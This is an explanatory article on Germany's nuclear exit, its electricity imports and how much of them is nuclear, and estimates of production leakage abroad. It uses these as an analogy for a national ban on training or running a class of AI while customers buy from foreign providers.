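# Germany's nuclear phase-out, imported electricity, and what they suggest about a national ban on a class of AI

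## What Germany banned and what it left legal

Germany stopped producing nuclear electricity on 15 April 2023, when the operators of Isar 2, Emsland and Neckarwestheim 2 shut down the country's last three power reactors. Reactors had supplied about a quarter of German electricity in 1990 and still supplied 13 percent in 2021. The phase-out, which Germans call the *Atomausstieg* (nuclear exit), took more than two decades and was reversed once. The resulting statute bans new power reactors but leaves much of the nuclear business legal. Plants in Germany still enrich uranium and make reactor fuel for customers abroad, and German households still use power from French, Swiss and Czech reactors when Germany imports it.

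Governments may face a similar choice about artificial intelligence. A state could ban a kind of AI system within its borders while its companies kept buying the same service from abroad. Germany banned nuclear power at home but kept sharing a grid with neighbours that still used it, so its record may offer evidence about how such an arrangement works out.

### From the agreement of 2000 to the debate of 2026

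Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's coalition of Social Democrats and Greens reached an agreement with the electricity companies in 2000, which parliament made law in April 2002. The law ended the licensing of new power reactors and gave each existing one a quota of electricity it could produce from 1 January 2000 onward. Lexmea's *Atomgesetz*, an online edition of the statute, lists the quotas: 8.70 terawatt-hours (billions of kilowatt-hours) for Obrigheim, the oldest plant, and 217.88 for the much younger Brokdorf. A reactor lost its right to run once it used up its quota. The law therefore set no closing dates, and a plant that stood idle for repairs could close later. The quotas gave reactors an average working life of about 32 years.

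In late 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's coalition of conservatives and Free Democrats raised the quotas by enough for roughly twelve more years of operation. After the accident at the Fukushima plant in Japan in March 2011, Merkel suspended the extension and the government took eight of the 17 reactors off the grid. That summer parliament made their closure permanent, withdrew the extra quotas and set a closing date for each of the other nine, with the last three scheduled to close at the end of 2022. The Federal Constitutional Court largely upheld the exit in December 2016. But it objected that parliament had offered no compensation to companies that had invested between 28 October 2010 and 16 March 2011 in justified reliance on the longer lifetimes. The federal environment ministry later drafted an amendment to correct this.

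Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led Germany to keep its last three reactors running for another three and a half months. An amendment of December 2022 moved their end date to 15 April 2023, on condition that the operators used only the fuel already in the plants. It also exempted the reactors from the safety review required every ten years, which they had last completed in 2009.

Chancellor Friedrich Merz said in March 2026 that the exit is irreversible, but in June a group of former plant managers and nuclear engineers told the government in a letter that reactivation was "a technically feasible and sensible option", as World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) reported. Euronews' *Kernenergie* (2026) carried a similar call from experts in late November. On 4 December, Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete*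 (2026) treated Germany as the big open question on a continent otherwise returning to nuclear power. Official work on the exit, meanwhile, concerns dismantling the plants. Deutscher Bundestag's *Bericht zum Rückbau von Atomkraftwerken vorgelegt* (2026), published on 26 November, summarises a government report finding that the operators can meet their dismantling obligations for the next three financial years.

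### What the Atomic Energy Act forbids

The Atomic Energy Act (*Atomgesetz*) works through licences. *Fragen zur Genehmigung von Atomkraftwerken* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2024), a briefing by the German parliament's research service, summarises the rules. Section 7 requires a licence to build or run any fixed installation that produces, treats, processes or splits nuclear fuel, or that reprocesses spent fuel, which means recovering usable uranium and plutonium from it. In 2002 parliament added a sentence that rules out new licences only for installations that split nuclear fuel to generate electricity commercially and for those that reprocess spent fuel.

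Producing and processing nuclear fuel require a licence but are not banned. A company may be licensed to do either if it meets the ordinary conditions on reliability, expertise, safety, insurance and protection against sabotage. Research reactors are also outside the ban, since they do not generate electricity for sale. Parliament rewrote the Act's statement of purpose to cover commercial electricity rather than nuclear technology in general. Since 2002, one aim of the Act has been to bring the use of nuclear energy "for the commercial generation of electricity" to an orderly end, and authorities must keep that aim in mind when they exercise discretion.

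For existing reactors, the Act instead took away only the right to run at power. Each plant's licence also covered many other activities, such as storing the fuel left in the reactor vessel. The rest of the licence and the operator's duties under it stayed in force until the authorities granted a separate licence for decommissioning.

Lawyers disagree about whether this wording allows closed plants to restart. Most legal commentators, according to the parliamentary briefing, think the ban on new licences covers only new plants, so it would not by itself prevent rebuilding or restarting an old one. In an opinion Greenpeace published in 2022, a lawyer argued that the same sentence also forbids restarting closed plants. On either reading, parliament would have to change the Act, because the right to produce electricity has lapsed by statute. This would be necessary even if a restart is technically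 feasible, as the former managers say it is.

The ban applies to installations in Germany, and Section 7 does not mention buying electricity. A German utility can buy power from Cattenom, a French nuclear plant near the border, and supply it to a factory without either company breaking the phase-out rules.

### The fuel plants at Gronau and Lingen

The ban did not cover Germany's uranium enrichment plant at Gronau, in North Rhine-Westphalia, or its nuclear fuel factory at Lingen, in Lower Saxony. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the reaction, while most reactors need fuel with 3.5 to 5 percent. An enrichment plant raises the share by spinning uranium in gaseous form in centrifuges, which move the slightly heavier molecules toward the wall and leave the lighter ones nearer the centre. A fuel factory then makes the enriched uranium into rods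 and bundles the rods into assemblies that fit a particular reactor.

Urenco, a company with plants in four countries, runs Gronau. World Nuclear News' *German uranium oxide storage facility commissioned* (2026) gives the licensed capacity as up to 4.5 million separative work units a year, the industry's measure of enrichment effort. By a common rule of thumb, a large reactor uses between 100,000 and 150,000 units a year, so that capacity would supply at least thirty reactors, though Germany runs none. In October 2026 Urenco also opened a store at Gronau for up to 59,000 tonnes of uranium oxide. It will hold depleted uranium left over from enrichment, which plants in France and Britain convert to oxide. The store isn't strong evidence of expansion, because the state government had required it under a licence from 2005, and Urenco would have to put the leftover material somewhere even if it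 stopped enriching.

The British and Dutch governments each own a third of Urenco, and the German utilities RWE and E.ON share the remaining third. In November 2026 Nieuws.nl's *Duitsland wil belang in uraniumverrijker Urenco kopen* (2026) relayed a German newspaper report that the German government was ready to pay €4 billion for the utilities' share. taz's *Ausstieg aus dem Atomausstieg* (2026), drawing on Reuters, described the motive as geostrategic and added that the government and the companies declined to comment, so the planned purchase remains unconfirmed. If it goes ahead, the German state, having closed its own country's reactors, will own a third of a company that supplies reactors in other countries.

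The factory at Lingen has caused more trouble. It belongs to Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a subsidiary of the French company Framatome, and employs about 400 people making fuel for customers around the world. In March 2022 Advanced Nuclear Fuels applied to produce fuel for the VVER-1000, a Soviet-designed reactor, under licence from a subsidiary of Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear corporation. Four such reactors operate in the European Union, in Bulgaria and the Czech Republic, according to World Nuclear News' *Approval for VVER fuel production in Germany* (2026). The Czech Republic borders Germany and trades power with it, so Germany could end up importing electricity generated with fuel from Lingen.

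The Lower Saxony environment ministry reluctantly issued the licence, dated 22 July 2026, on behalf of the federal government (Niedersächsisches Ministerium für Umwelt, Energie und Klimaschutz, *Änderungsgenehmigung nach § 7 Abs. 1 Atomgesetz*, 2026). The state's environment minister, Christian Meyer, belongs to the Greens, the party that had done most to bring about the nuclear exit, and he called the Russian involvement fundamentally wrong. But the ministry said it had found no grounds in the Atomic Energy Act to refuse. The federal government had already told the state that the security services' assessment of sabotage and espionage gave no legal basis for a refusal. Under the ministry's conditions, Rosatom's staff may enter only in exceptional cases and under supervision, and the factory must scan every finished fuel rod that arrives from Russia for signs of tampering.

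ntv's *Brennelementfabrik bereitet Produktion vor* (2026) reported that the factory was preparing production by early October. On 11 November the state's higher administrative court rejected emergency applications from a resident and an environmental group. It cited the ministry's conditions and found no evident risk of sabotage, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Gericht weist Eilanträge gegen Fertigung russischer Brennelemente in Lingen ab*. That ruling is final, but it followed only a summary examination, and the main case is still open. A week later the environmental group BUND and the anti-nuclear group Ausgestrahlt filed their full grounds in that case. They dispute that the state had to approve the application, as Matthies (2026) explained in *Brennelementefabrik Lingen*.

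Most of the public dispute over the Lingen fuel factory has been about Russia. That fits current law, because opponents can't use the ban on power reactors to stop a fuel factory. The focus on Russia also means that a win for the plaintiffs might not change whether making nuclear fuel is legal in general.

### How electricity crosses the border

An auction determines how much power Germany imports, rather than any official in Berlin. European electricity markets are divided into bidding zones, areas within which wholesale power has a single price at any given time. Germany and Luxembourg share one zone, France is another, and Italy and Sweden each contain several. Traders buy and sell within a zone as if the grid had no bottlenecks, but the capacity of the lines limits what they can trade between zones.

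Within each zone, the auction accepts power plants in order of cost. A generator normally offers its output at about what it costs to produce one more megawatt-hour, which for a coal or gas plant is mostly fuel and carbon allowances. Wind and solar farms have almost no such cost, so they come first. Reactors are cheap to run once built, so they also come early. Coal and gas plants follow, in an order that shifts with fuel and carbon prices. The auction works up this list, called the merit order, until supply meets demand, and the last plant accepted sets the price that all accepted plants receive.

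Market coupling links the zones' electricity markets. Every day around noon, power exchanges across Europe pool the bids and offers for the following day, and grid operators report how much power the lines between zones can carry. For each quarter of an hour, a single algorithm then calculates which offers to accept and how much power each zone will import or export, to maximize the total gain to buyers and sellers. In effect, it moves power from cheaper zones to more expensive ones until prices are equal or the lines are full. Traders can adjust their positions until shortly before delivery.

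A country may import electricity while its own plants stand ready because the imports are cheaper. Suppose the home zone needs 60 gigawatts. It has 50 gigawatts of supply at €40 per megawatt-hour or less, and another 20 gigawatts of gas plants that generate at €90 per megawatt-hour. Without trade, 10 gigawatts of gas would run and the price would be €90. If a neighbour has 15 gigawatts to spare at €45, importing 10 gigawatts would be cheaper than running the gas plants.

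- If the lines can carry 5 gigawatts, the home zone imports 5 and runs 5 gigawatts of gas. The price at home stays at €90, but production costs fall by €225,000 an hour.
- If the lines can carry 12 gigawatts, the home zone imports 10 and runs no gas at all. Both zones then pay €45.

In the second case, 20 gigawatts of working gas plants sit idle at home. Imports on that scale would then show only that foreign power was cheaper at that hour. A real shortage would also raise imports, so nobody can tell the two apart from trade figures alone. Germany often exports power at midday, when its solar output is high, and imports it after sunset. Over full years, it had long exported more than it imported, but in 2023 it became a net importer.

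Closing a reactor removes a block of cheap offers from the German list. The auction algorithm replaces them with the next cheapest offers that the transmission lines can deliver, which may come from a German gas plant, a Danish wind farm or a Dutch power station. Bids in the joint auction include a price and a quantity but not the kind of plant, so a German buyer on the exchange can neither request nor refuse nuclear power.

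### Production bans, use bans and leakage

A *production ban* forbids making something at home but leaves buying it from abroad legal, as Germany's rule for nuclear electricity does. A *use ban* forbids buying or using something at home, wherever it was made. The ban on leaded petrol for cars is an example, since it applies at the pump no matter which country the fuel came from. A state can pass either kind of ban or both.

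*Leakage* is the part of a banned or restricted activity that reappears abroad because of the ban. If a country closes its cement kilns to cut pollution, and foreign kilns raise their output to supply the same builders, the extra foreign output is leakage. If home production falls by 100,000 tonnes and foreign production rises by 30,000 as a result, the leakage rate is 30 percent. Only production caused by the ban counts. A French reactor that would have produced the same electricity anyway adds nothing to leakage, even if some of its power now goes to Germany instead of Italy. Import statistics record only what crossed the border, so calculating leakage requires an estimate of what foreign plants would have produced if the German reactors had stayed open.

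The same pattern could arise with AI. Suppose a state forbids a *class of AI*, meaning systems that the law defines by, for instance, what they can do or how much computing went into training them. No company may train or run such a system on the state's territory, but the law puts no duty on customers, so the state has a production ban without a use ban. A hospital group or a software firm then opens an account with a *foreign provider*, a company that runs the model in another country and sells access to it across the border. The state's own developers lose a line of business while their former customers keep the service, and any extra computing the foreign provider runs as a result is leakage. The state might also let its manufacturers go on selling specialised equipment to the foreign data centres, much as Germany lets the Lingen plant go on making fuel for reactors abroad.

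## How much electricity Germany imports and how much of it is nuclear

Germany was a net exporter of electricity every year from 2003 to 2022. It became a net importer in 2023, the year its last reactors closed, and remained one in 2024 and 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, imports and exports were almost equal. Agencies count these totals slightly differently but broadly agree on them. The nuclear share of the imports is harder to determine, because power from different plants mixes in the grid and the European auction doesn't pair individual sellers with individual buyers.

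### The trade balance since 2010

The annual figures below are in terawatt-hours (TWh) and come from BDEW (2026), the association of German energy and water companies. Net imports are imports minus exports, so they are negative in years when Germany exported more than it imported.

| Year | Imports | Exports | Net imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 42.2 | 59.9 | −17.7 |
| 2011 | 49.7 | 56.0 | −6.3 |
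| 2012 | 44.2 | 67.3 | −23.1 |
| 2013 | 38.4 | 72.2 | −33.8 |
| 2014 | 38.9 | 74.4 | −35.6 |
| 2015 | 33.6 | 85.4 | −51.8 |
| 2016 | 27.0 | 80.7 | −53.7 |
| 2017 | 28.4 | 83.4 | −55.0 |
| 2018 | 31.5 | 82.7 | −51.2 |
| 2019 | 39.6 | 74.5 | −34.9 |
| 2020 | 47.6 | 68.5 | −20.9 |
| 2021 | 51.8 | 72.3 | −20.5 |
| 2022 | 49.9 | 78.2 | −28.3 |
| 2023 | 69.1 | 60.8 | 8.3 |
| 2024 | 80.3 | 56.1 | 24.2 |
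| 2025 | 78.5 | 60.7 | 17.8 |

Germany's export surplus shrank in 2011, when the government took eight reactors off the grid, then grew for six years in a row. It later fell well below its peak before the energy crisis of 2022 pushed it up again. *Electricity generation in Germany in 2025* (Burger and Gandhi, 2026) attributes the 2022 surplus to high wholesale prices, which led German coal and gas plants to produce for export while many French reactors were out of service.

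Germany's electricity trade balance changed by more than 52 TWh between 2022 and 2024. German reactors produced 34.7 TWh in 2022, according to AG Energiebilanzen's *Bruttostromerzeugung in Deutschland nach Energieträgern* (2026), so their closure can't explain the whole change.

Estimates of the balance also differ by source. For 2025, Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the federal network regulator, put net imports at 21.9 TWh, compared with 17.8 TWh from BDEW and 16.9 TWh from AG Energiebilanzen, a working group that compiles German energy statistics. Some analysts count the trades that companies schedule, while others count the power metered at the border. They also differ on whether to treat Luxembourg as a foreign country, since it shares Germany's bidding zone. Luxembourg took 3.5 TWh from Germany that year. The highest and lowest figures differ by 5 TWh, or about 1 percent of German consumption.

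Germany's net electricity imports fell to 1.3 TWh in the first half of 2026, from 9.6 TWh a year earlier. In the first quarter Germany was a net exporter by 2.6 TWh, its first quarter of net exports since late 2023, according to *Electricity market in the first quarter of 2026*, a report on SMARD, the regulator's data platform. Onshore wind farms produced 23 percent more than in the calm first quarter of 2025, and German wholesale prices fell below the average in neighbouring countries. In the second quarter Germany was a net importer again, by 3.9 TWh, according to SMARD's *The electricity market in the second quarter of 2026* (2026). Gandhi's *Public net electricity generation in Germany in the First Half of 2026* (2026) gives the same total for the half-year.

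Germany returned to net exports of electricity in the third quarter of 2026. Exports were 28.7 percent higher than a year earlier and imports 28.3 percent lower, according to *Stromerzeugung im 3. Quartal 2026*, which the Federal Statistical Office (Destatis) published on 4 December. SMARD had counted net imports of 8.3 TWh in the third quarter of 2025. For January to September 2026, the Office counted 49.2 TWh of imports and 48.8 TWh of exports, according to Maksimenko (2026), *Deutschlands Stromexporte legen deutlich zu*. The percentage changes in that article imply net imports of nearly 18 TWh in the same months of 2025, so almost the whole deficit disappeared within a year.

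Some of this improvement may not last. The first quarter of 2025 had exceptionally little wind, which makes 2026 look better by comparison. In the third quarter of 2026, wholesale prices rose by 52 percent in Germany but by 65 percent on average in neighbouring countries and by 144 percent in France, which made German power more attractive to foreign buyers. The growth of solar power will probably last longer. By mid-2026 Germany had 103 gigawatts of solar capacity, over 15 gigawatts more than a year earlier.

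### Why imports cost more than exports

Germany bought and sold almost the same amount of electricity in those nine months, but it paid €5.7 billion for its imports and received €4.3 billion for its exports. Per megawatt-hour, that is about €116 for imports and €87 for exports. Maksimenko cautions that these averages come from foreign trade statistics and don't correspond directly to prices on the power exchange.

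Most of the gap arises because Germany tends to export at midday, when solar power pushes the price down, and to import after sunset. In Electricity Maps' *Electricity Grid Review 2025*, the average price for each hour of the day in 2025 ranged from €46 to €141 per megawatt-hour. Average net exports peaked at 2.2 gigawatts around midday, and average net imports peaked at 4.7 gigawatts in the early evening.

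If a country sells 10 gigawatt-hours at noon for €50 per megawatt-hour and buys 10 gigawatt-hours in the evening for €130 per megawatt-hour, its net electricity imports are zero, but it spends €800,000 more than it earns.

A heatwave in June 2026 made this pattern extreme. Between 18 and 30 June, power for delivery from 8am to 8pm cost an average of €88 per megawatt-hour, while power for the other twelve hours cost €174. Air conditioners kept demand high after dark, there was little wind, and some conventional plants were offline for summer maintenance. Over the second quarter, solar farms supplied 37 percent of Germany's electricity exports, according to SMARD.

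The gap between import and export prices had been much smaller a year earlier, at about €11 per megawatt-hour, calculated from the percentage changes Maksimenko reports. Higher gas prices are a likely reason the gap widened, since gas plants often set the evening price, while additional solar panels kept midday prices low.

According to the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany usually imports electricity when producing it at home would cost more, so its imports don't mean that it overpaid.

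### How analysts count imports and trace their origin

News reports often state how much electricity Germany imported from France or Denmark. In *Where do Germany's electricity imports come from?*, Schäfer, Buckley and colleagues (2025) tested how much these figures depend on the method used. They applied seven methods to hourly 2024 data for the German-Luxembourg bidding zone.

Most analysts start from scheduled commercial exchanges, which European grid operators publish for each border and hour. Suppose that in one hour the schedules list 3 gigawatt-hours from France to Germany, 1 from Germany to France and 2 from Germany to Austria. There are at least three ways to count Germany's imports:

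- Adding up everything that comes in gives 3 gigawatt-hours. For the whole of 2024, this gross count comes to 77.2 TWh.
- Subtracting exports from imports at each border gives 2 gigawatt-hours, all from France. The total for 2024 falls to 66.9 TWh.
- Subtracting all exports from all imports gives zero, because Germany sold as much as it bought. Adding up only the hours in which Germany was a net importer gives 43.3 TWh for 2024.

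However, electricity doesn't always flow as scheduled. It spreads across all available lines, so part of a sale from France to Germany may travel through Belgium. Grid operators also make late adjustments to keep the system balanced. Schäfer and colleagues got 40.8 TWh when they used metered flows instead of schedules and again netted them over all borders.

*Flow tracing* also uses metered flows. It assigns imported electricity to its sources by following physical flows through the grid. One version assumes that all the electricity a country generates mixes with all the electricity that flows in, and that the same mix goes to its own consumers and to the countries it exports to. This version counts foreign electricity entering Germany as an import even in hours when Germany is a net exporter, and its total for 2024 is 62.3 TWh. Another version mixes only a country's net exports with the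 incoming electricity, and its total is again 40.8 TWh.

Schäfer and colleagues estimated how much of the imported electricity came from each type of plant by multiplying the imports from each country by that country's generation mix in the same hour. If reactors produced 70 percent of French electricity in some hour, each gigawatt-hour imported from France in that hour counts as 0.7 gigawatt-hours of nuclear power. Nuclear was the largest source under most of the methods, at 14.6 to 21.5 TWh. That would be 3.1 to 4.6 percent of the zone's consumption in 2024.

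The nuclear figure varies less than the almost twofold range in total imports would suggest, mainly because France's contribution stays between 14.6 and 20.6 TWh. France borders Germany and exports more than it imports over the year by any method. Denmark's contribution ranges from 0.35 to 18.2 TWh. The low figure comes from a method that pools the net exports of all European countries and ignores geography. Denmark often sells a lot of electricity across the German border but is seldom a large net exporter when Germany is buying, which suggests that much of the electricity it sells to Germany has come from Norway and Sweden.

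### A three-country example

Suppose that a country with only reactors generates 40 gigawatt-hours in an hour, uses 30 and sends 10 to a neighbour that has only wind farms. The wind country generates 20 gigawatt-hours, uses 20 and sends 10 to the home country, which has no other imports. The nuclear share of the home country's imports depends on the method:

| Method | Source of the 10 gigawatt-hours | Nuclear share |
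|---|---|---|
| Flows at the border, multiplied by the neighbour's generation mix | The wind country, which generates only wind power | 0% |
| Flow tracing that mixes in local generation | A blend of 20 gigawatt-hours of wind power and 10 of nuclear power | 33% |
| Net exports pooled across all countries | The nuclear country, the only net exporter | 100% |

All three answers come from the same data. They differ because nobody can observe which power the wind country kept and which it passed on, so each method relies on a different assumption about that split.

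Now suppose that the home country also borders the nuclear country. The day-ahead auction settles only each zone's *net position*, meaning how much it sells or buys on balance. The nuclear country sells 10 gigawatt-hours, the home country buys 10, and the wind country's net position is zero. An algorithm then works out the schedules between neighbours, and it could book the 10 gigawatt-hours either directly across the shared border or through the wind country. Under the border method, the home country's imports would count as entirely nuclear in the first case and entirely wind in the second, even though every plant would run the same way and every buyer would pay the same price in both.

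This is why Schäfer and colleagues conclude that the origin of imports mostly has no direct economic meaning. Trading closer to delivery doesn't solve the problem, because the trading system books those deals along paths through several zones and the published data don't record where each path begins and ends. Schäfer and colleagues recommend using net positions for economic analysis and stating clearly which ones. For 2024, the joint day-ahead auction alone gives imports of 35.7 TWh. Adding day-ahead trade with markets outside that auction, mainly Switzerland, raises the figure to 43.0 TWh. The auction's results therefore leave out trade with Switzerland, one of the neighbours that still run reactors.

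All of these methods also assume that a country's exports have the same mix of sources as its total generation. But if Germany bought one more gigawatt-hour from France, a French gas plant or hydroelectric dam might supply it while the reactors ran as before. Estimating leakage requires knowing the *marginal supply*, the plants that produce more when demand rises by one unit, and these methods can't identify it.

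### Nuclear power's share in 2025

SMARD's *The electricity market in 2025* (2026) put nuclear at 22.0 percent of Germany's electricity imports in 2025, down from 27.5 percent in 2024 but still the largest source. Electricity Maps, a company that publishes data on power grids, put nuclear at 3.9 percent of all electricity consumed in Germany in 2025, down from 4.4 percent.

The two percentages differ mostly because SMARD's is a share of imports and Electricity Maps' is a share of consumption. SMARD's 22.0 percent is about 14.3 TWh, or 3.1 percent of the 465.9 TWh that Germany drew from the grid. Electricity Maps' 3.9 percent is roughly 17 TWh of the 444.2 TWh it counts as consumption. The remaining gap of about 3 TWh probably comes from the methods. According to Schäfer and colleagues, SMARD nets schedules at each border, while Electricity Maps uses a kind of flow tracing that mixes in local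 generation.

The nuclear share of Germany's imports depends on which import total is used. If 14.3 TWh of nuclear electricity is 22.0 percent, that implies total imports of about 65 TWh, which is the figure after netting flows at each border. SMARD's headline figure of 76.2 TWh is for gross imports, and nuclear would be 19 percent of that. Dividing by the year's net imports of 21.9 TWh would give 65 percent, but this would be misleading because it compares nuclear imports with the difference between total imports and total exports.

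German reactors produced 140.6 TWh in 2010 and 69.1 TWh in 2021, according to AG Energiebilanzen. Nuclear imports in 2025 were between a fifth and a quarter of the 2021 figure. Not all of these imports are new, since Germany already imported over 50 TWh of electricity from its neighbours in 2021.

### Does Germany depend on French reactors?

Over a year, Germany gets only a small share of its electricity from French nuclear plants, though politicians and commentators who oppose the nuclear exit sometimes say the country now depends on them. In 2025 Germany imported 13.7 TWh from France by SMARD's count, less than 3 percent of consumption, and that includes French power from other kinds of plant. Electricity Maps' higher figure of 17.7 TWh is still only 4 percent. Denmark sold the most electricity at the German border, 19.4 TWh, and the Netherlands sold nearly as much as France. In the first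 half of 2026, Gandhi counted 5.1 TWh imported from France and 1.2 TWh exported to it.

In 2022, many French reactors were out of service and Germany's net electricity exports rose, which is also evidence against German dependence on French electricity. But Germany still had three reactors of its own then, and its coal plants ran more than usual, so it might not cope as easily with a similar shortfall today.

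Wholesale electricity in 2025 averaged €61 per megawatt-hour in France and €89 in Germany, so German buyers had good reason to import from France whenever the lines had room. Importing because it is cheaper doesn't by itself make Germany dependent. AG Energiebilanzen goes further, saying higher imports indicate neither dependence on other countries nor a shortage at home.

Annual totals can hide hours when power is scarce. On 12 December 2024, between 8 and 9 in the morning, the German-Luxembourg zone had almost no wind or solar power. It imported a net 17.7 gigawatt-hours, according to Schäfer and colleagues, more than a quarter of the 66.9 gigawatt-hours it consumed. Later that day the price reached €936 per megawatt-hour, the highest of the year, which suggests that spare plants were few or very expensive to run. Hours like this one would show that Germany depends on its neighbours if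 German plants could not have filled the gap. Even then, Germany would depend on neighbouring countries' power in general, and only partly on French reactors.

### Does Germany import hardly any nuclear power?

Germany imports a substantial amount of nuclear electricity, although defenders of the exit sometimes call it negligible. The 14 to 17 TWh it imported in 2025 was only 3 to 4 percent of its consumption, but that equals between two-fifths and half of what its last three reactors produced in 2022, their final full year. According to SMARD, nuclear was also the largest single source of Germany's imports in 2024, 2025 and the first quarter of 2026.

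Denmark is the largest seller, which can make the claim look better than it is. Denmark has no nuclear power plants, so a method that applies the Danish generation mix to all power crossing the border from Denmark counts none of it as nuclear. But some of that power comes from Sweden, which has reactors. Flow tracing counts part of the Swedish power as nuclear, as in the three-country example.

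## What replaced the output of the closed reactors

Germany's electricity trade balance can't show how much production the nuclear exit moved abroad. German reactors produced about 64 TWh less in 2017 than in 2010, according to Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha's *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019), yet Germany's export surplus grew by 37 TWh over the same years. After 2022 the balance moved toward imports by much more than the last three reactors had produced. For the closures to explain both changes, they would have to have reduced foreign production in the 2010s and then raised it by more than the lost output in the 2020s, and neither is plausible. Fuel prices, the weather, new wind and solar farms and repairs at French reactors were also changing German trade. Estimates of leakage therefore compare the actual Germany with a hypothetical one that had the same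 weather and fuel prices but kept its reactors running.

### The formula

The leakage rate compares production with and without the ban over the same period:

Leakage rate = (foreign production with the ban − foreign production without it) ÷ (home production without the ban − home production with it)

For the nuclear exit, home production is the output of German reactors. If foreign production means electricity from any kind of plant, the formula gives the share of the lost output that other countries made up. If it means nuclear electricity only, the formula gives the share of the banned activity that moved abroad. The two rates are very different. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below are for electricity of any kind.

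Researchers usually estimate the change in foreign production from the change in German net imports. If people abroad use as much electricity as before, the two are equal apart from transmission losses. A fall in exports therefore counts as much as a rise in imports. If Germany stops selling 1 TWh to the Netherlands, plants there or in neighbouring countries have to produce it instead, so production moves abroad even though no extra power enters Germany.

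### Germany with and without the closures

Jarvis and colleagues studied the years 2010 to 2017, when Germany closed ten of its 17 reactors. They started with a simple comparison of the twelve months before and after 15 March 2011, matching hours with similar *net demand* (electricity demand minus renewable output). At any level of net demand, reactors produced about 5 gigawatt-hours less per hour after that date. Hard coal plants produced 2 to 3 gigawatt-hours more. Lignite plants added about 1 when demand was low, and gas plants added about 2 on average and up to 6 when demand was very high. This fits the merit order, because lignite plants are cheap to run and have spare capacity mainly when demand is low, while many gas plants start only when demand is high.

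A before-and-after comparison becomes less reliable as the years pass. Coal prices fell sharply between 2011 and 2015 while gas prices rose, so coal plants would have displaced gas plants even if no reactor had closed. Jarvis and colleagues therefore trained a machine-learning model to predict each large power plant's hourly output. The model, a random forest, averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts the data by a series of conditions, such as whether net demand is high or whether a plant is cheaper to run than the one setting the price.

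Jarvis and colleagues trained the model on about 4.5 million hourly observations. Its inputs included net demand, weather, fuel and carbon costs, and the amount of cheaper capacity available elsewhere. They treated each border connection as another power plant. If France sent 100 megawatt-hours to Germany in an hour, they counted it as 100 megawatt-hours of output from the French border, and if Germany sent the same amount to France, they counted it as minus 100. They could then use the model to estimate changes in trade in the same way as changes in a coal plant's output.

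They then made two sets of predictions. One used actual net demand. For the other, they assumed the closed reactors would have run at 80 percent of capacity on average and subtracted that output from the demand other plants had to meet. The difference between the two is the estimated effect of the closures. The table gives yearly averages in TWh from March 2011 to the end of 2017.

| Source | With the closures | Without the closures | Change | Share of lost nuclear output |
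|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 86.2 | 139.4 | −53.2 | |
| Hard coal | 118.3 | 89.8 | +28.5 | 54% |
| Net imports | −17.2 | −27.4 | +10.2 | 19% |
| Gas | 39.8 | 31.6 | +8.3 | 16% |
| Lignite | 160.4 | 154.3 | +6.1 | 11% |
| Oil | 11.1 | 10.7 | +0.4 | 1% |

Dividing 10.2 by 53.2 gives a leakage rate of about 19 percent. German fossil plants made up almost all of the rest.

The closures reduced Germany's average electricity trade surplus from 27.4 to 17.2 TWh. Germany was a net exporter with or without them, so the sign of the trade balance alone doesn't show that some generation moved abroad.

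The closures also raised German wholesale prices by an estimated $1.80 per megawatt-hour, or 3.9 percent. Jarvis and colleagues put the total cost to society at about $12 billion a year, mostly from roughly 1,100 additional deaths a year caused by air pollution, mainly from hard coal. When they used readings from pollution monitors near the plants instead of reported emissions, they estimated fewer than 500 deaths.

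In the journal version of the study, *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) put the cost lower, at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. They still found that coal plants and net imports had made up most of the lost output. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, explained that the new version used data up to 2019 and that the finding held after allowing for faster investment in renewables. The 19 percent figure comes from the 2019 version and covers the years to 2017.

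### How reliable is the 19 percent?

The model predicts yearly totals much better than single hours. On data held back from training, it explained 61 percent of the variation in plants' hourly operating rates and 93 percent of the variation in their yearly averages. This is reassuring because the leakage rate depends on yearly totals. But Jarvis and colleagues had hourly data for individual plants only from 2015 onward and had to assume that plants behaved similarly before then. Their method also doesn't yield conventional standard errors, so the 19 percent figure has no margin of error.

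They also assumed that the closures didn't change electricity prices in neighbouring countries, because modelling every neighbour's market would have required too much data. In a coupled market, prices abroad would probably rise too. They acknowledge that imports would then cost Germany more than they calculated. Foreign customers might also use a little less electricity, in which case foreign production would rise by less than German net imports and the true leakage rate would be below 19 percent.

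Another problem may push the estimate the other way. The model estimates how trade responds to net demand from ordinary fluctuations, many caused by the weather. A cold, still evening that raises net demand in Germany often raises it in France and the Netherlands too, so they have less power to sell. Closing a German reactor doesn't raise net demand in neighbouring countries, so imports might respond more strongly to a closure than to those fluctuations.

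The predicted trade levels also differ considerably from the official record. BDEW's figures give an average export surplus of about 37 TWh a year for 2011 to 2017, more than twice the 17.2 TWh in the table. Differences in how each source counts trade could explain part of the gap. An error that affects both predictions equally would cancel out when one is subtracted from the other, but it is not certain that the error is equal.

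Even the amount of nuclear output Germany lost is somewhat uncertain. Two of the eight reactors that closed in 2011, Krümmel and Brunsbüttel, had been out of service with technical problems since 2007. If they would never have restarted anyway, closing them permanently did not reduce Germany's electricity supply. Altogether, the evidence supports a leakage rate of very roughly a fifth for those years.

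### Did renewables replace the reactors?

Some analysts credit renewables with most of the replacement. *Impacts of Germany's nuclear phase-out on electricity imports and exports* (Loreck, Hermann and colleagues, 2013), a report by the Öko-Institut research group for Greenpeace, compared 2011 with 2010. Nuclear output fell by 23 percent. Growth in renewable output equalled two-thirds of that fall, and the drop in Germany's export surplus equalled the other third.

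This accurately describes what changed in the electricity mix, and it rebuts the claim that Germany simply replaced its reactors with imported power. Renewables grew even more over the longer run. According to Jarvis and colleagues, wind, solar and hydroelectric output rose from 60.6 TWh in 2010 to 157.1 TWh in 2017, an increase larger than the entire fall in nuclear output.

But most of those wind and solar farms might have been built anyway. If the reactors had kept running, the farms' output would have displaced coal and gas or been exported. Renewables replaced the reactors in the causal sense only to the extent that the closures led Germany to build more wind and solar farms.

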